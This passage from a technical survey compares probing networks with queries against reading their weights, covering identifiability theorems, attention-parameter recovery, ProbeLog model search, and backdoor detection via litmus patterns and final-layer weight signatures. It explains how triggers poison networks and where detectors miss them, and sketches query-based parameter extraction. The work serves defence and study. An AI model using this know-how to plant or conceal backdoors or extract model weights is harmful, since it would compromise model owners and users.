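| 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.2 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0 |
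| 1 | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.45 − 0.8 + 0.35 = 0 |

Below 0.55 all three neurons output zero, and above 0.65 their contributions cancel. Between those points the function rises to 0.05 and falls back to zero, forming a triangle. Changing 0.55 and 0.65 to 0.52 and 0.68 produces a wider triangle with a height of 0.08. Both networks output zero at all five probes, but they compute different functions.

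More probes make the gaps smaller, but a narrower hat always fits into one of them. Sarangi and colleagues conclude that no finite set of probes can identify all ReLU networks. Choosing each probe based on earlier responses would not help. After any finite number of probes that all return zero, the network could still be either zero everywhere or a hat that fits between the probes. An analytic function can't be a hat, because if it is zero on a whole interval, it is zero everywhere.

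Some algorithms recover ReLU networks from queries, but they need additional assumptions. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) lists several for shallow networks. One assumes that the neurons' incoming weight vectors are linearly independent, which rules out the hat, whose three neurons all have the same incoming weight. Another only approximates the function, for inputs drawn from a normal distribution.

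### An approximate guarantee

For ReLU networks in general, Sarangi and colleagues replace exact identification with a statistical guarantee. They draw the probes at random from a distribution of inputs. With high probability, any network of the same design that matches the target on these probes also matches it on all but a small fraction ε of inputs from that distribution.

The basic idea is simple. If another network differs from the target on more than 1% of inputs, each random probe has more than a 1% chance of exposing the difference. The chance that 128 probes all miss it is less than 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28%, and with 1,000 probes it is less than 0.005%. However, this calculation considers one alternative network, and the guarantee has to cover all of them at once. That raises the sufficient number of probes to

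N = (6/ε) · [q·L·ln(48e·L·(H + 1)/ε) + ln(2/δ)]

where L is the number of layers, H the number of hidden neurons and δ the permitted probability of failure. For a ReLU network with the same widths as the INRs and ε = δ = 0.01, N is about 31 million. This figure is enough in the worst case and may be much larger than a typical network needs. With the hidden activations recorded as well, a similar formula gives about 9 million.

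The guarantee also limits the average error. If the outputs never exceed B in size, the root-mean-square difference between the two networks is at most 2B√ε, or 0.2 for B = 1 and ε = 0.01. But the error may still be as large as the outputs allow on 1% of inputs, and the guarantee does not cover inputs that the chosen distribution never produces. A backdoor, which changes a network's behaviour only when a rare trigger is present, can easily go undetected for either reason.

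### Recording the hidden neurons

Recording the values of the hidden neurons along with the outputs greatly reduces the number of probes, because it splits one large nonlinear problem into many small linear ones. If xᵢ(p) is the list of values in layer i for the probe p, and σ is the activation function, then

σ⁻¹(xᵢ(p)) = Wᵢxᵢ₋₁(p) + bᵢ

The recorded values provide both xᵢ and xᵢ₋₁, so only the weights Wᵢ and biases bᵢ are unknown, and the equation is linear in them.

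For example, suppose a tanh neuron has one input and outputs 0.462 when the input is 0 and 0.905 when it is 1. Inverting tanh gives 0.5 and 1.5. The bias is the first number, 0.5, and the weight is the difference between the two, 1. A neuron with 32 inputs has 32 weights and a bias, so solving for them takes 33 equations, and each probe supplies one. The same 33 probes work for every neuron in every layer.

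In general, when each probe also records hidden activations, the number of probes required is one more than the largest width. A tanh network with widths 2, 32, 32 and 1 needs 33 such probes, compared with 2,371 without hidden activations, so recording them means running the network about 72 times less often. The amount of data hardly changes, because each of the 33 probes yields 65 numbers (two hidden layers of 32 neurons and one output), or 2,145 in total, compared with 2,371 from outputs alone.

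One fewer probe would not be enough in general, as Sarangi and colleagues show for tanh networks with one input, one output and a hidden layer of m neurons. The output neuron has m weights and a bias, or m + 1 unknowns, but m probes supply only m equations. These unknowns can therefore change without affecting any recorded value, and for almost every such network this changes the network's output on other inputs.

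This result has more conditions than the one for outputs alone. The activation must be injective, meaning that different inputs give different outputs, because otherwise the inverse σ⁻¹ does not exist. That excludes sine, which has the same value at 0.5 and about 2.64, and ReLU, which turns every negative number into zero. The activation also cannot be a polynomial.

In addition, the theorem covers almost all parameter settings, but not all. For instance, if two neurons in a layer have the same incoming weights and bias, they always have the same value, so no number of probes can show how the next layer divides its weights between them.

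The benchmark INRs use sine, so the figure of 33 does not apply to them. Sarangi and colleagues have a weaker result for any analytic activation, which requires q + q_max + 1 probes, where q_max is the number of parameters in the largest layer. For the INRs, this gives 1,185 + 1,056 + 1 = 2,242, hardly fewer than with outputs alone. HiddenProbe's 128 probes would be more than enough for a tanh network of this size but are far fewer than the 2,242 for the benchmark networks. The theorem therefore suggests why hidden activations might help, but it does not explain HiddenProbe's scores. HiddenProbe's probes are also learned, so they may not behave like random ones.

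### Attention layers

Softmax attention is analytic, so the 2q + 1 theorem applies directly. Its structure also makes more efficient methods possible.

Bhattamishra and colleagues study a single attention head that outputs one number. A matrix W determines how much attention the last token pays to each token, and a vector v determines what each token contributes to the output. With tokens of dimension d, their algorithm recovers both from d + d² queries:

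1. With only one token in the sequence, all the attention goes to it and W has no effect. Sending the d standard basis vectors one at a time reveals the entries of v.
2. With two tokens, the softmax reduces to a sigmoid. Since v is now known, the output shows how the attention is divided between the tokens. Inverting the sigmoid turns this share into a linear equation for one column of W, and d such equations determine the column.

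Querying a model with several attention heads returns only the sum of the heads' outputs. Bhattamishra and colleagues also show that the parameters of such a model are not always identifiable. For instance, if two heads have the same W, only the sum of their v vectors affects the output. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, therefore merge such heads and recover the merged version, which computes the same function.

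They separate the heads by repeating a token. The query consists of one altered token followed by m copies of another. After subtracting the output for a single copy, the response with H heads is

R(m) = Σₕ cₕrₕ / (m + rₕ)

where rₕ depends on W and cₕ on v. The 2H responses for m = 1, …, 2H determine all the rₕ and cₕ. With one head, for example, R(1) = 2 and R(2) = 1.5 have the ratio (2 + r)/(1 + r) = 4/3, so r = 2 and c = 3. Further queries with sums of the chosen vectors show which values belong to the same head.

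With random query vectors, the complete algorithm takes exactly 4Hd² − 2H + 1 queries, all of which can be chosen in advance. For H = 8 heads and d = 64, that is 131,057 queries, or about four for each number recovered.

These algorithms assume that the learner can enter arbitrary vectors as tokens and receive exact outputs, which is not how commercial language models work. Bhattamishra and colleagues mention that Carlini and colleagues' 2024 attack on production models recovered only limited information, such as a model's width and an embedding matrix.

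Sarangi and colleagues consider stacks of several attention layers, without the feed-forward and normalisation layers of a full transformer. If the learner can record the output of every layer, d(2h + 1) + 1 probes are enough to determine almost every such stack, where h is the largest number of heads in a layer. That number does not depend on the number of layers.

### Identifying one network from a known list

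The theorems so far concern probes that distinguish all the networks a design allows. Herrmann and colleagues consider an easier problem. In their model, an "interrogator" has a list D of different functions and must identify which one it has been given in as few queries as possible. It knows everything about the functions on the list and has unlimited time to plan.

An interrogator with a list D of distinct candidate functions never needs more than |D| − 1 queries to identify which one a network computes. Any two functions on the list differ on some input, so querying that input splits the list into smaller groups. The interrogator can split each group the same way until every function is on its own, which takes at most |D| − 1 splits. All the inputs can be chosen in advance, so 999 fixed queries are always enough for a list of 1,000 functions.

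This applies to ReLU networks too. The hat argument works only if hats can always be made narrower, but a finite list has a narrowest hat, and a query can be placed inside it.

Choosing queries adaptively does not improve the worst case. Suppose each function ξᵢ returns every number unchanged except i, for which it returns zero. Querying the number 7 reveals only whether the function is ξ₇. If it is not, all the other candidates remain, so identifying one of 1,000 such functions can take 999 queries, however they are chosen. Bhattamishra and colleagues also note that functions that single out one input cannot be learned efficiently from queries alone.

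On other lists, adaptive queries help a great deal. Herrmann and colleagues prove this with a general version of the artificial languages in their LSTM zoo, using k letters instead of four. Each run after the first is longer than the first by a fixed amount between 1 and M, so there are Mᵏ⁻¹ languages. A query is the beginning of a string, and the response lists the letters that may come next, or nothing if the string is complete or breaks the rules.

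An adaptive interrogator identifies the language in about M(k − 1) queries by starting with one copy of each of the first two letters and repeatedly appending the only letter allowed next.

A fixed set of queries is guaranteed to determine the length of the last run only if it covers all Mᵏ⁻² combinations of lengths for the earlier runs. For each combination, it takes M − 1 queries to distinguish the M possible lengths of the last run. The table shows the result for M = 6.

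| Letters | Languages | Adaptive queries (about) | Fixed queries (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 216 | 18 | 180 |
| 6 | 7,776 | 30 | 6,480 |
| 8 | 279,936 | 42 | 233,280 |

Each additional letter adds about six adaptive queries but multiplies the number of fixed queries by six. Fewer adaptive queries are needed because each response shows which query to make next. The responses of the functions ξᵢ do not show this.

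### Enough information can still be hard to decode

A set of responses can determine a network even when no practical method can recover the network from them. For attention, Kim and Kim prove that the responses to all sequences of three tokens determine the merged heads, but their algorithm for recovering the heads needs sequences of up to 2H + 1 tokens.

Rounding makes the problem worse, because the theorems assume exact responses. In the formula for R(m), the responses of two heads with c = 1, one with r = 1 and the other with r = 1.01, differ by less than 0.00001 from those of a single head with c = 2 and r = 1.005 when m = 1, 2, 3 and 4. The two cases are different in theory, but a small measurement error would make it impossible to tell whether there are one or two heads. Kim and Kim prove that when the output errors are small enough, the errors in the recovered parameters are at most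 a constant times the output errors. But that constant depends on the network and the queries, and no upper limit on it holds for all networks.

The single-head algorithm has a similar weakness when one token gets nearly all the attention. If its share is measured as 0.99999 instead of 0.9999, inverting the sigmoid gives 11.5 instead of 9.2. Bhattamishra and colleagues avoid this by choosing queries that keep the attention weights away from 0 and 1. Their method then tolerates small errors in the outputs, under some conditions on the size of the parameters.

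For the same reason, the difference between smooth and ReLU networks matters less in practice than in theory. Softplus, ln(1 + e^(βx))/β, is an analytic function that comes close to ReLU when β is large. With β = 1,000, the first hat from the example still has a height of about 0.049. Its outputs at the five probes are no longer exactly zero, which is enough for the theorem to apply, but none is larger than 2 × 10⁻²⁵, which is too small for any predictor to use.

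To test how well networks can be reconstructed from their responses, Sarangi and colleagues trained a student network to reproduce the responses of a teacher of the same design, using either the final outputs alone or the activations of every layer. The first teacher was a tanh network with widths 1, 4, 4 and 1, for which the theorems require 67 probes with outputs alone and 5 with hidden activations. With hidden activations, the student became almost exact once it had enough probes. With outputs alone, it improved slowly and kept a much larger error.

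According to the theorem, a student that exactly matched the teacher's outputs at 67 random probes would compute the same function as the teacher. If any error remains with that many probes, training must have failed to find an exact match. Hidden activations make training easier because they provide each layer's true inputs and outputs, so each layer can be fitted separately.

The second teacher was a ReLU network whose output zigzags. The student could not reconstruct it from outputs alone, but with access to hidden activations it came close to an exact reconstruction using far fewer probes. Sarangi and colleagues note that a ReLU network's output rarely changes direction so many times, so this was a deliberately hard case.

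The third teacher had two attention layers with two heads each and used tokens of dimension 4. Here the student needed fewer probes than the theorems require. When it had the outputs of both layers, it became almost exact with 9 probes instead of 21. When it had only the final output, it needed about 31 instead of 193.

Predicting a property is easier than any of these reconstructions, because the predictor can ignore most of the function. But the predictor still has to learn from examples how to decode the responses, and the theorems don't specify how many examples that takes. In the LSTM experiments of Herrmann and colleagues, for example, a short adaptive strategy existed, but only some training runs found it.

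## What only one of the two approaches can see

Many different sets of weights compute the same function, so even a perfect reconstruction of a network's function would not answer every question about the network. Dayan and colleagues sort the tasks in this field by whether the answer depends on the function alone or on the particular weights, and by whether the answer is a list of numbers or another network.

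| Task | Examples | Output-only probing | Metanetworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function to numbers | Test accuracy, class of an INR's picture | Yes, with enough probes and smooth activations | Yes |
| Weights to numbers | Norm of the weights, curvature of the loss | Not in general | Yes, if the biases within each hidden layer differ |
| Function to function | Editing the picture in an INR | Only with an extra part that generates weights | Yes, if the networks are large enough and the biases differ |
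| Weights to weights | Pruning masks, gradients | No | Yes, if the biases within each hidden layer differ |

"Yes" means that the approach can approximate any continuous map of that kind, not that training will find it.

### Equal functions with different weights

Two networks each have one input x, one ReLU neuron and no biases. The first multiplies x by 2 and the neuron's output by 3. The second uses the weights 1 and 6 instead. Since 3·max(0, 2x) = 6·max(0, x), they give the same output for every input. But the squared norm of the weights is 2² + 3² = 13 in the first network and 1² + 6² = 37 in the second.

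A predictor that receives only outputs must give the same answer for both networks, because their outputs match on every input. No choice of probe can change this, whereas a better-placed probe can always expose a ReLU hat function. The outputs do limit the possible norms, because any two positive weights with a product of 6 have a squared norm of at least 12. In a real zoo, such a predictor might even estimate the norm fairly well if networks that behave alike also tend to have similar norms, but rescaling a neuron would break that correlation. StatNN, the simplest weight-reader, doesn't depend on it, because the mean and variance of a layer's n weights give their sum of squares exactly, as n·(mean² + variance).

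Dayan and colleagues' other example is the curvature of the loss, which researchers use to estimate a model's uncertainty and to trace the influence of training examples. Suppose the only training example is x = 1 with the correct answer 6. For an incoming weight a and an outgoing weight b, the squared error is (ab − 6)², and its second derivatives with respect to a and b are 2b² and 2a² when ab = 6. Their sum is 26 when a = 2 and b = 3, and 74 when a = 1 and b = 6. Both networks answer the example perfectly, but raising a by 0.1 increases the squared error to 0.09 in the first and 0.36 in the second.

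Recording the hidden neuron would distinguish the two networks, since at x = 1 its value is 2 in one and 1 in the other. Sarangi and colleagues proved that, for activation functions such as tanh, the weights of almost every network can be recovered from its hidden activations, and so can every weight-level property.

### Why metanetworks need distinct biases

Reading the weights doesn't give a metanetwork access to every property of them. Dayan and colleagues construct two ReLU networks with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output. All biases are zero and every connection has a weight of 1. The networks differ only in which neurons of the first hidden layer feed each neuron of the second:

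| Neuron in the second hidden layer | Inputs in network A | Inputs in network B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | 1 and 2 |
| 3 | 3 and 4 | 3 and 4 |
| 4 | 4 and 1 | 3 and 4 |

The weight matrix between the hidden layers has rank 3 in A and rank 2 in B. Reordering neurons never changes a matrix's rank, so A is not a reordered version of B. But in both networks, every neuron in the first hidden layer connects to two neurons in the second, and every neuron in the second receives connections from two in the first. All neurons in a layer therefore receive the same messages in A as in B, and a graph metanetwork makes the same prediction for both. Input-probing can't distinguish A from B either, even if it records the hidden neurons, because in both networks every neuron in the first hidden layer outputs max(0, x), every neuron in the second outputs 2·max(0, x), and the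 final output is 8·max(0, x).

The difficulty goes away if no two neurons in the same hidden layer have equal biases. A metanetwork can then sort each layer's neurons by bias, which puts all reordered versions of a network in the same order, and process the result as an ordinary list. Dayan and colleagues prove that, under this condition, metanetworks can approximate every continuous property that reordering doesn't change.

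To find out how often trained networks meet the condition, they rounded the biases of 60,000 MNIST INRs to different levels of precision.

| Precision of the biases | INRs with distinct biases in each hidden layer |
|---|---|
| Full | 100% |
| 16 bits | 98.0% |
| 12 bits | 72.7% |
| 8 bits | 0.6% |

The collapse at 8 bits is a case of the birthday problem. A layer of 32 neurons has 496 pairs of biases, and 8 bits allow only 256 values, so about two pairs per layer would match even if the biases were uniformly distributed. By the same reasoning, a layer of 1,000 neurons would have about eight matches at 16 bits, so wide networks may fail the condition at ordinary precision.

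A metanetwork can still be useful when some neurons have equal biases, because those neurons usually differ in their weights and it can also sort them by the size of their incoming weights. There are several such orderings, and at least one worked for about 80% of the 8-bit INRs, but many INRs at 6 bits or fewer had none that worked.

### Editing what a network computes

An INR editor takes one INR and returns another that stores a changed picture. The usual test is dilation, which thickens the strokes of an MNIST digit. The correct result depends only on the picture, so output-only probing provides all the information needed. Kahana and colleagues nevertheless consider ProbeGen unsuitable for editing or creating networks, because it uses only a model's inputs and outputs and makes no predictions about layers or weights. A second network could generate new weights from the responses, and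 Sarangi and colleagues give theoretical guarantees for learning maps between functions from probes. For a single INR, it would be simpler to run it at every pixel, edit the picture and train a new INR on the result.

Metanetworks can output weights directly, but they normally return a network of the same size as the one they read, which limits the possible edits. Suppose the edit turns f(x) into |f(x) − 3|, and the input is again f(x) = 6·max(0, x). The result stays at 3 up to x = 0, falls to zero at x = 0.5 and then rises. Its graph has two bends, but a network with a single ReLU neuron can produce only one. Dayan and colleagues prove a general version of this limit for ReLU networks of any fixed size. They give zooming out as a more practical example, because the new picture has to contain both a smaller copy of the old one and its surroundings. They also prove that the limit disappears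 when the networks are large enough and have distinct biases.

They therefore had the metanetwork output eight networks instead of one and averaged those networks' outputs to produce the edited picture. On the dilation test, the mean squared error fell from 0.0229 to 0.0136 for DWSNets and from 0.0196 to 0.0106 for the graph design of Lim and colleagues. The best earlier method had reached 0.0160. The metanetworks needed no additional parameters, but running the edited INR takes about eight times as much computation. The size of the improvement suggests that the output networks had limited performance on this task more than the metanetworks' ability to read weights had.

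### An answer for every weight

A pruning mask marks which weights to delete from a network, and a learned optimizer computes a change to each weight during training. Both depend on the individual weights, not just on the function the network computes. If a pruning rule deletes every weight below 1.5, the network with weights 2 and 3 keeps both, but the network with weights 1 and 6, which computes the same function, loses the 1 and then outputs zero for every input.

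Gradients differ too. Suppose the correct answer at x = 1 is 7 instead of 6. The squared error (ab − 7)² then has the gradient (−2b, −2a) at both networks, and one training step with a learning rate of 0.01 has these effects:

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Weights before the step | 2 and 3 | 1 and 6 |
| Gradient | −6 and −4 | −12 and −2 |
| Weights after the step | 2.06 and 3.04 | 1.12 and 6.02 |
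| Output at x = 1 after the step | 6.26 | 6.74 |

The two networks behaved identically before the step but differently after it, so a model's current outputs alone aren't enough to predict how it will respond to further training.

Output-only probing also provides no information about which position each hidden neuron occupies, which such tasks require. If two neurons in a hidden layer swap places, the network's responses stay the same, but the corresponding entries in the correct pruning mask must swap too. Equivariant layers make the same swap automatically. Dayan and colleagues prove that metanetworks can approximate any continuous equivariant map if the biases within each hidden layer are distinct.

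### Training history and different algorithms

Weights can also contain information about a network's training. In the one-neuron network, gradient descent with very small steps keeps a² − b² almost constant, because each step changes a in proportion to b and b in proportion to a. This quantity is −5 for the weights 2 and 3 and −35 for 1 and 6. If plain gradient descent produced both networks, they must have started from different weights, which could not be learned from their outputs. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, gradually brings a² − b² to zero, so the value also contains some information about whether training used weight decay and for how long.

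A model's behaviour also carries information about its training, since an early snapshot is usually less accurate than a late one. Outputs provide less of this information once they stop changing much, as may have happened in the late snapshots of Herrmann and colleagues' digit classifiers.

Herrmann and colleagues also point out that two networks can compute the same function with different algorithms, in which case querying them with inputs can't tell them apart. To find the largest of three numbers, for example, one network could compare the first two and then compare the larger with the third, while another could start with the last two. Their final outputs always agree, but for the numbers 5, 2 and 9, the intermediate result is 5 in the first network and 9 in the second.

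Separately trained networks rarely compute exactly the same function, so this limit is less strict in practice. Networks with different algorithms will often disagree on some unusual inputs, and querying them with those inputs can reveal the difference. A weight-reader won't necessarily learn to recognise algorithms just because the information is in the weights. Herrmann and colleagues warn that if the networks in a training set differ only superficially, the learned descriptions will reflect only those differences.

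### The practical limits of weight-reading

A network's weights and architecture determine its response to every input, so the advantages of input-probing are practical. For example, it works on closed models and unfamiliar architectures. Sarangi and colleagues attribute its large lead on CNN Wild Park to the fact that it doesn't depend on the architecture. This explanation fits the much smaller lead on CIFAR10-GS, where all networks share one design, but the two zoos also differ in other ways, such as Wild Park's many snapshots of each network.

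The designer of a metanetwork may also miss some symmetries. Han and colleagues list several besides reordering and the rescaling of ReLU neurons. Batch normalisation shifts and scales each neuron's values to a standard mean and spread, so multiplying the neuron's incoming weights by 10 doesn't affect the output, even if no other weight changes. The softmax function, which turns a classifier's final scores into probabilities, gives the same result if all the scores rise by the same amount. Adding 5 to every output bias therefore changes θ but not the probabilities. A metanetwork that isn't designed to account for these symmetries may change its prediction in both cases. An input-prober is unaffected by the second change only if it records the probabilities rather than the raw scores, which rise by 5.

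### When outputs mean different things

Input-probing also has an ordering problem, in the model's outputs. Kahana and colleagues acknowledge that ProbeGen requires each input and output dimension to have the same meaning in every model. The standard zoos meet this requirement because all their classifiers share one list of classes, but the classifiers in a public repository do not. For example, one model's outputs might be ordered dog, cat and another's cat, dog. Given an image of a dog, the first might output (0.9, 0.1) and the second (0.1, 0.9). These outputs mean the same thing, but a predictor that compares them position by position would treat them as opposites.

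How much this matters depends on the property being predicted. The two responses have the same entropy, so a predictor that estimates accuracy from confidence would be largely unaffected, but one that has to identify what a model recognises would fail. Reading the weights does not solve the problem either, because many metanetworks give output neurons codes that mark their position but not what they stand for.

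In *Can this Model Also Recognize Dogs?*, Kahana, Nathan and colleagues (2025) propose ProbeLog, which describes each of a model's outputs separately instead of the whole model. They developed it for search, so that a user can enter a concept such as "dog" and get back classifiers that have an output for it. Searching the models' documentation would often fail, because more than 30% of the 1.2 million Hugging Face models they examined had no description page, and another 29% had a page that was empty or an unfilled template.

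ProbeLog feeds the same fixed images p₁, …, pₙ to every model. The description of output i of model f is the list of that output's responses:

φ(f, i) = (fᵢ(p₁), fᵢ(p₂), …, fᵢ(pₙ))

An output's position in its model no longer matters. As a first test, the researchers fine-tuned ten differently pretrained vision transformers on the ten CIFAR-10 classes, giving 100 outputs to compare. Each output's description correlated mostly with those of the same class in other models, rather than with those of other classes in its own model.

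To compare two descriptions, ProbeLog first shifts and scales each to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It then measures the distance between them using only the k images that produce the highest responses from the output the user is searching with. The invented example below, with five images and k = 2, shows why this can help.

| Image | Dog output used for the search | Dog output of another model | Wolf output of another model |
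|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on a sofa | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Dog in a park | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Kitchen | −0.5 | −1.1 | −0.5 |
| Street | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Boat | −1.1 | −0.5 | −1.1 |
| Distance over all five images | – | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| Distance over the top two | – | 0.14 | 0.42 |

The wolf output is the closer match over all five images, because the two dog outputs happen to respond differently to kitchens and boats, but the other dog output is closer over the two images with dogs. Kahana and colleagues suspect that a model's responses are reliable only on images where its confidence is high, and mostly noise on the rest.

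To search by text, ProbeLog also uses CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures that converts images and text into vectors that are similar when the text fits the image. For the query "dog", ProbeLog takes the dot product of the word's vector with the vector for each probe image. The resulting list of numbers estimates how a dog output would respond to the same images, so ProbeLog can compare this list with the descriptions of real outputs.

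### How well the search works

The researchers tested ProbeLog on two collections. INet-Hub contains 1,500 models that they trained on various subsets of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, with more than 85,000 outputs in total. HF-Hub contains 71 models from Hugging Face with 400 outputs. The probes were 4,000 photographs drawn at random from COCO, a set of everyday scenes. The table shows how often the first result, or one of the first five, was correct. The last two columns give the first-result accuracy of two simpler methods, one that compares outputs over all the probes and one that averages the descriptions of all of a model's outputs.

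| Search with | Search in | ProbeLog, first result | ProbeLog, first five | All probes, first result | Model average, first result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INet-Hub output | INet-Hub | 72.8% | 92.6% | 59.9% | 0% |
| INet-Hub output | HF-Hub | 26.1% | 43.6% | 14.8% | 13.9% |
| HF-Hub output | INet-Hub | 40.6% | 58.6% | 15.3% | 21.0% |
| Text | INet-Hub | 43.8% | 68.0% | 16.9% | 0% |
| Text | HF-Hub | 34.0% | 53.7% | 22.6% | 17.8% |

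For a text search in INet-Hub, guessing would be right about 0.1% of the time. ProbeLog's first result is right 43.8% of the time, which is far better but still less than half.

Averaging a model's outputs makes their order irrelevant, but it also obscures the individual concepts. Models in INet-Hub have about 57 outputs each, so one concept has little influence on the average, and averaging never succeeds in text searches there. It works somewhat better in HF-Hub, probably because those models have only about six outputs each.

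The choice of probe images matters much more here than for predicting accuracy. Dead Leaves images, the computer-generated shapes that worked as well as learned probes on the CIFAR-10 classifiers, gave a correct first result in only 1.0% of text searches in INet-Hub. COCO photographs reached 43.8%, pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion 47.0%, and ImageNet photographs, which resemble the models' own training data, 55.4%. To test whether a classifier recognises dogs, the probes apparently need to include images of something like a dog. COCO has no medical images, so Kahana and colleagues expect searches for medical concepts to need other probes.

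ProbeLog also needs far more queries than ProbeGen's 128. Doubling the number of probes from 4,000 to 8,000 raised the accuracy of text searches in INet-Hub only from 43.8% to 47.8%. Running thousands of images through each of a million models would take a lot of computation, and the researchers did not have the resources to try it. To reduce the computation, they gave each model a different random sample of the 8,000 images and estimated the missing responses with matrix factorisation, a technique also used to recommend films. If two outputs respond alike to the images they share, the responses of one help to fill the gaps in the other. With this method, 4% of the images per model worked as well as 15% without it. The finished descriptions are easy to store and search. Those for INet-Hub take up 1.4 GB, compared with 400 GB for the models themselves.

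ProbeLog requires each output to stand for one concept, as in a classifier. An image generator's outputs are pixels, so describing them one at a time would not show which concepts it has learned. Kahana and colleagues note that an earlier search method for generative models needed about 50,000 samples per model, because it summarised the whole distribution of a model's outputs. They expect feeding the same ordered inputs to every generator to reduce this number substantially, but have not tested it.

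## Hidden backdoors as a test of both approaches

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a network give an answer an attacker chose whenever a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in its input. On other inputs, the network behaves normally. *Universal Litmus Patterns* (Kolouri, Saha and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a traffic-sign classifier that classifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign whenever the sign carries a certain sticker. If f is the network, g adds the trigger to an image x, and t is the attacker's target class, then f(g(x)) = t, while f(x) is still correct.

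Ordinary accuracy tests miss backdoors because their inputs don't contain the trigger, and a fixed set of queries seems likely to miss them for the same reason. A black-and-white patch of 5 × 5 pixels can form 2²⁵, or about 34 million, patterns, before counting different colours or positions. In general, no finite set of queries can rule out a backdoor in a ReLU network.

Reading the weights looks more promising, since they have to store the backdoor's rule whether or not an input contains the trigger. But a method that reads weights has to distinguish signs of a backdoor from the ordinary differences between training runs.

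### Litmus patterns

Kolouri and colleagues nevertheless detected backdoors with ten or fewer fixed queries. Their "universal litmus patterns", developed five years before ProbeGen, are learned in the same way as the probes in vanilla probing. Training minimises

Σₙ L(h(fₙ(z₁), …, fₙ(z_M)), cₙ) + λ Σₘ R(zₘ)

Here z₁, …, z_M are the patterns, h is a simple classifier, cₙ is the label of network n, either clean or poisoned (containing a backdoor), and L is the classification error. The term R adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours smooth patterns. With ten patterns and 43 types of traffic sign, h receives 430 numbers per network. The researchers also switched off random neurons in the target networks during training so that the patterns would depend less on the details of any one network.

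The researchers made 20 small triggers and used ten for the training networks and the other ten for the test networks. The table gives the AUC, the chance that the detector scores a random poisoned network higher than a random clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1. For comparison, they trained a classifier on the networks' responses to random noise.

| Target networks | Clean and poisoned | Noise, best result | 1 pattern | 5 patterns | 10 patterns |
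|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 900 + 900 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 500 + 500 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Traffic signs, VGG design | 1,000 + 1,000 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Traffic signs, ResNet design | 1,000 + 1,000 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Tiny-ImageNet photographs | 1,000 + 1,000 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

On the VGG traffic-sign networks, a version of Neural Cleanse, which searches each network for a trigger, scored 0.74. It took about 30 minutes per network, compared with 20 milliseconds for the litmus patterns.

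The patterns also worked on VGG and ResNet networks of random depth and width, and could transfer between the two designs with some loss of accuracy. Trigger size also affected detection. Five patterns trained on 7 × 7 triggers detected 5 × 5 triggers in traffic-sign networks with an AUC of 0.83, and the reverse gave 0.80.

### Why queries without the trigger can work

Kolouri and colleagues suggest that a poisoned network learns the trigger as a key feature of the target class. Convolutional networks respond to a feature almost regardless of its position, so one litmus pattern can contain many trigger-like shapes. A poisoned network will probably react to one of them, even if none matches its trigger exactly.

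On MNIST, a single noise image was enough for an AUC of 0.94, so poisoning must have changed how those networks respond to inputs unrelated to the trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes this effect in general, reporting that in practice slightly altered triggers often still work and that a poisoned network also differs from a clean one on some inputs without any trigger. Litmus patterns depend on these side effects, so a backdoor with fewer of them should be harder to find.

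The tests with new triggers were also fairly easy, because all the triggers were small patches of the same size within each dataset. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) criticises the method for implicitly assuming that the defender knows the trigger's size and for requiring so many networks to be trained. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), a similar detector, MNTD, is trained on networks with more varied triggers, of random shape, size and transparency. Both methods generalise well to kinds of trigger absent from their training, but MNTD can also require thousands of training networks.

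### Marks in the final layer

Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021), in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, look for backdoors without running the network or training on other networks. They read only the final layer, where each class has a row of weights that multiply the features computed by the earlier layers. A training step changes the row of class i by

η · (yᵢ − ŷᵢ) · z

where η is the learning rate, z is the list of features, yᵢ is 1 if the image's label is i and 0 otherwise, and ŷᵢ is the predicted probability of i. The factor in brackets is positive only for images with label i. If the features come from a ReLU, they are never negative, so only those images can raise the row's weights.

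In a clean network, therefore, only pictures of dogs increase the weights in the "dog" row. Suppose an attacker adds a trigger to pictures of other animals and labels them "dog". A poisoned picture of a cat still has many cat features, so it raises the "dog" row's weights for those features as well as for the trigger. The "dog" row gets such increases from every class, so its average weight should end up unusually high.

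To detect this, Fields and colleagues average each row and apply Dixon's Q-test, which divides the gap between the two highest averages by the full range:

Q = (highest − second highest) / (highest − lowest)

For example, if the eight averages in a network are −0.04, −0.03, −0.03, −0.02, −0.02, −0.01, 0 and 0.06, then Q = 0.06/0.10 = 0.6. With eight classes, a value above 0.468 indicates an outlier with 90% confidence.

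They tested this on 676 networks from TrojAI, a US government programme on backdoors. For triggers that were coloured polygons, a threshold of 0.38 missed 2% of poisoned networks and wrongly flagged 3.8% of clean ones. Triggers that apply an Instagram filter to the whole image were harder to detect. At a false-positive rate of 9%, the share of poisoned networks missed is 2% in the paper's text but 16% in its table. Backdoors that used more poisoned training images produced a stronger signal. The test failed on a network that estimates people's ages, because the target row's average started unusually low and the backdoor did not raise it enough to stand out.

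The signature does not appear in every kind of model. *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code* (2024) looked for it in models that detect defects in programs and found no major shift in the target class's weights, even in four models where fine-tuning on poisoned data could change only the final layer.

### A detector with 62 indicators

Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* that a single average is not enough to detect a backdoor, because a backdoor can also raise the target class's bias, or change the spread of that class's weights while leaving their average almost the same. The effect depends on the trigger and the architecture.

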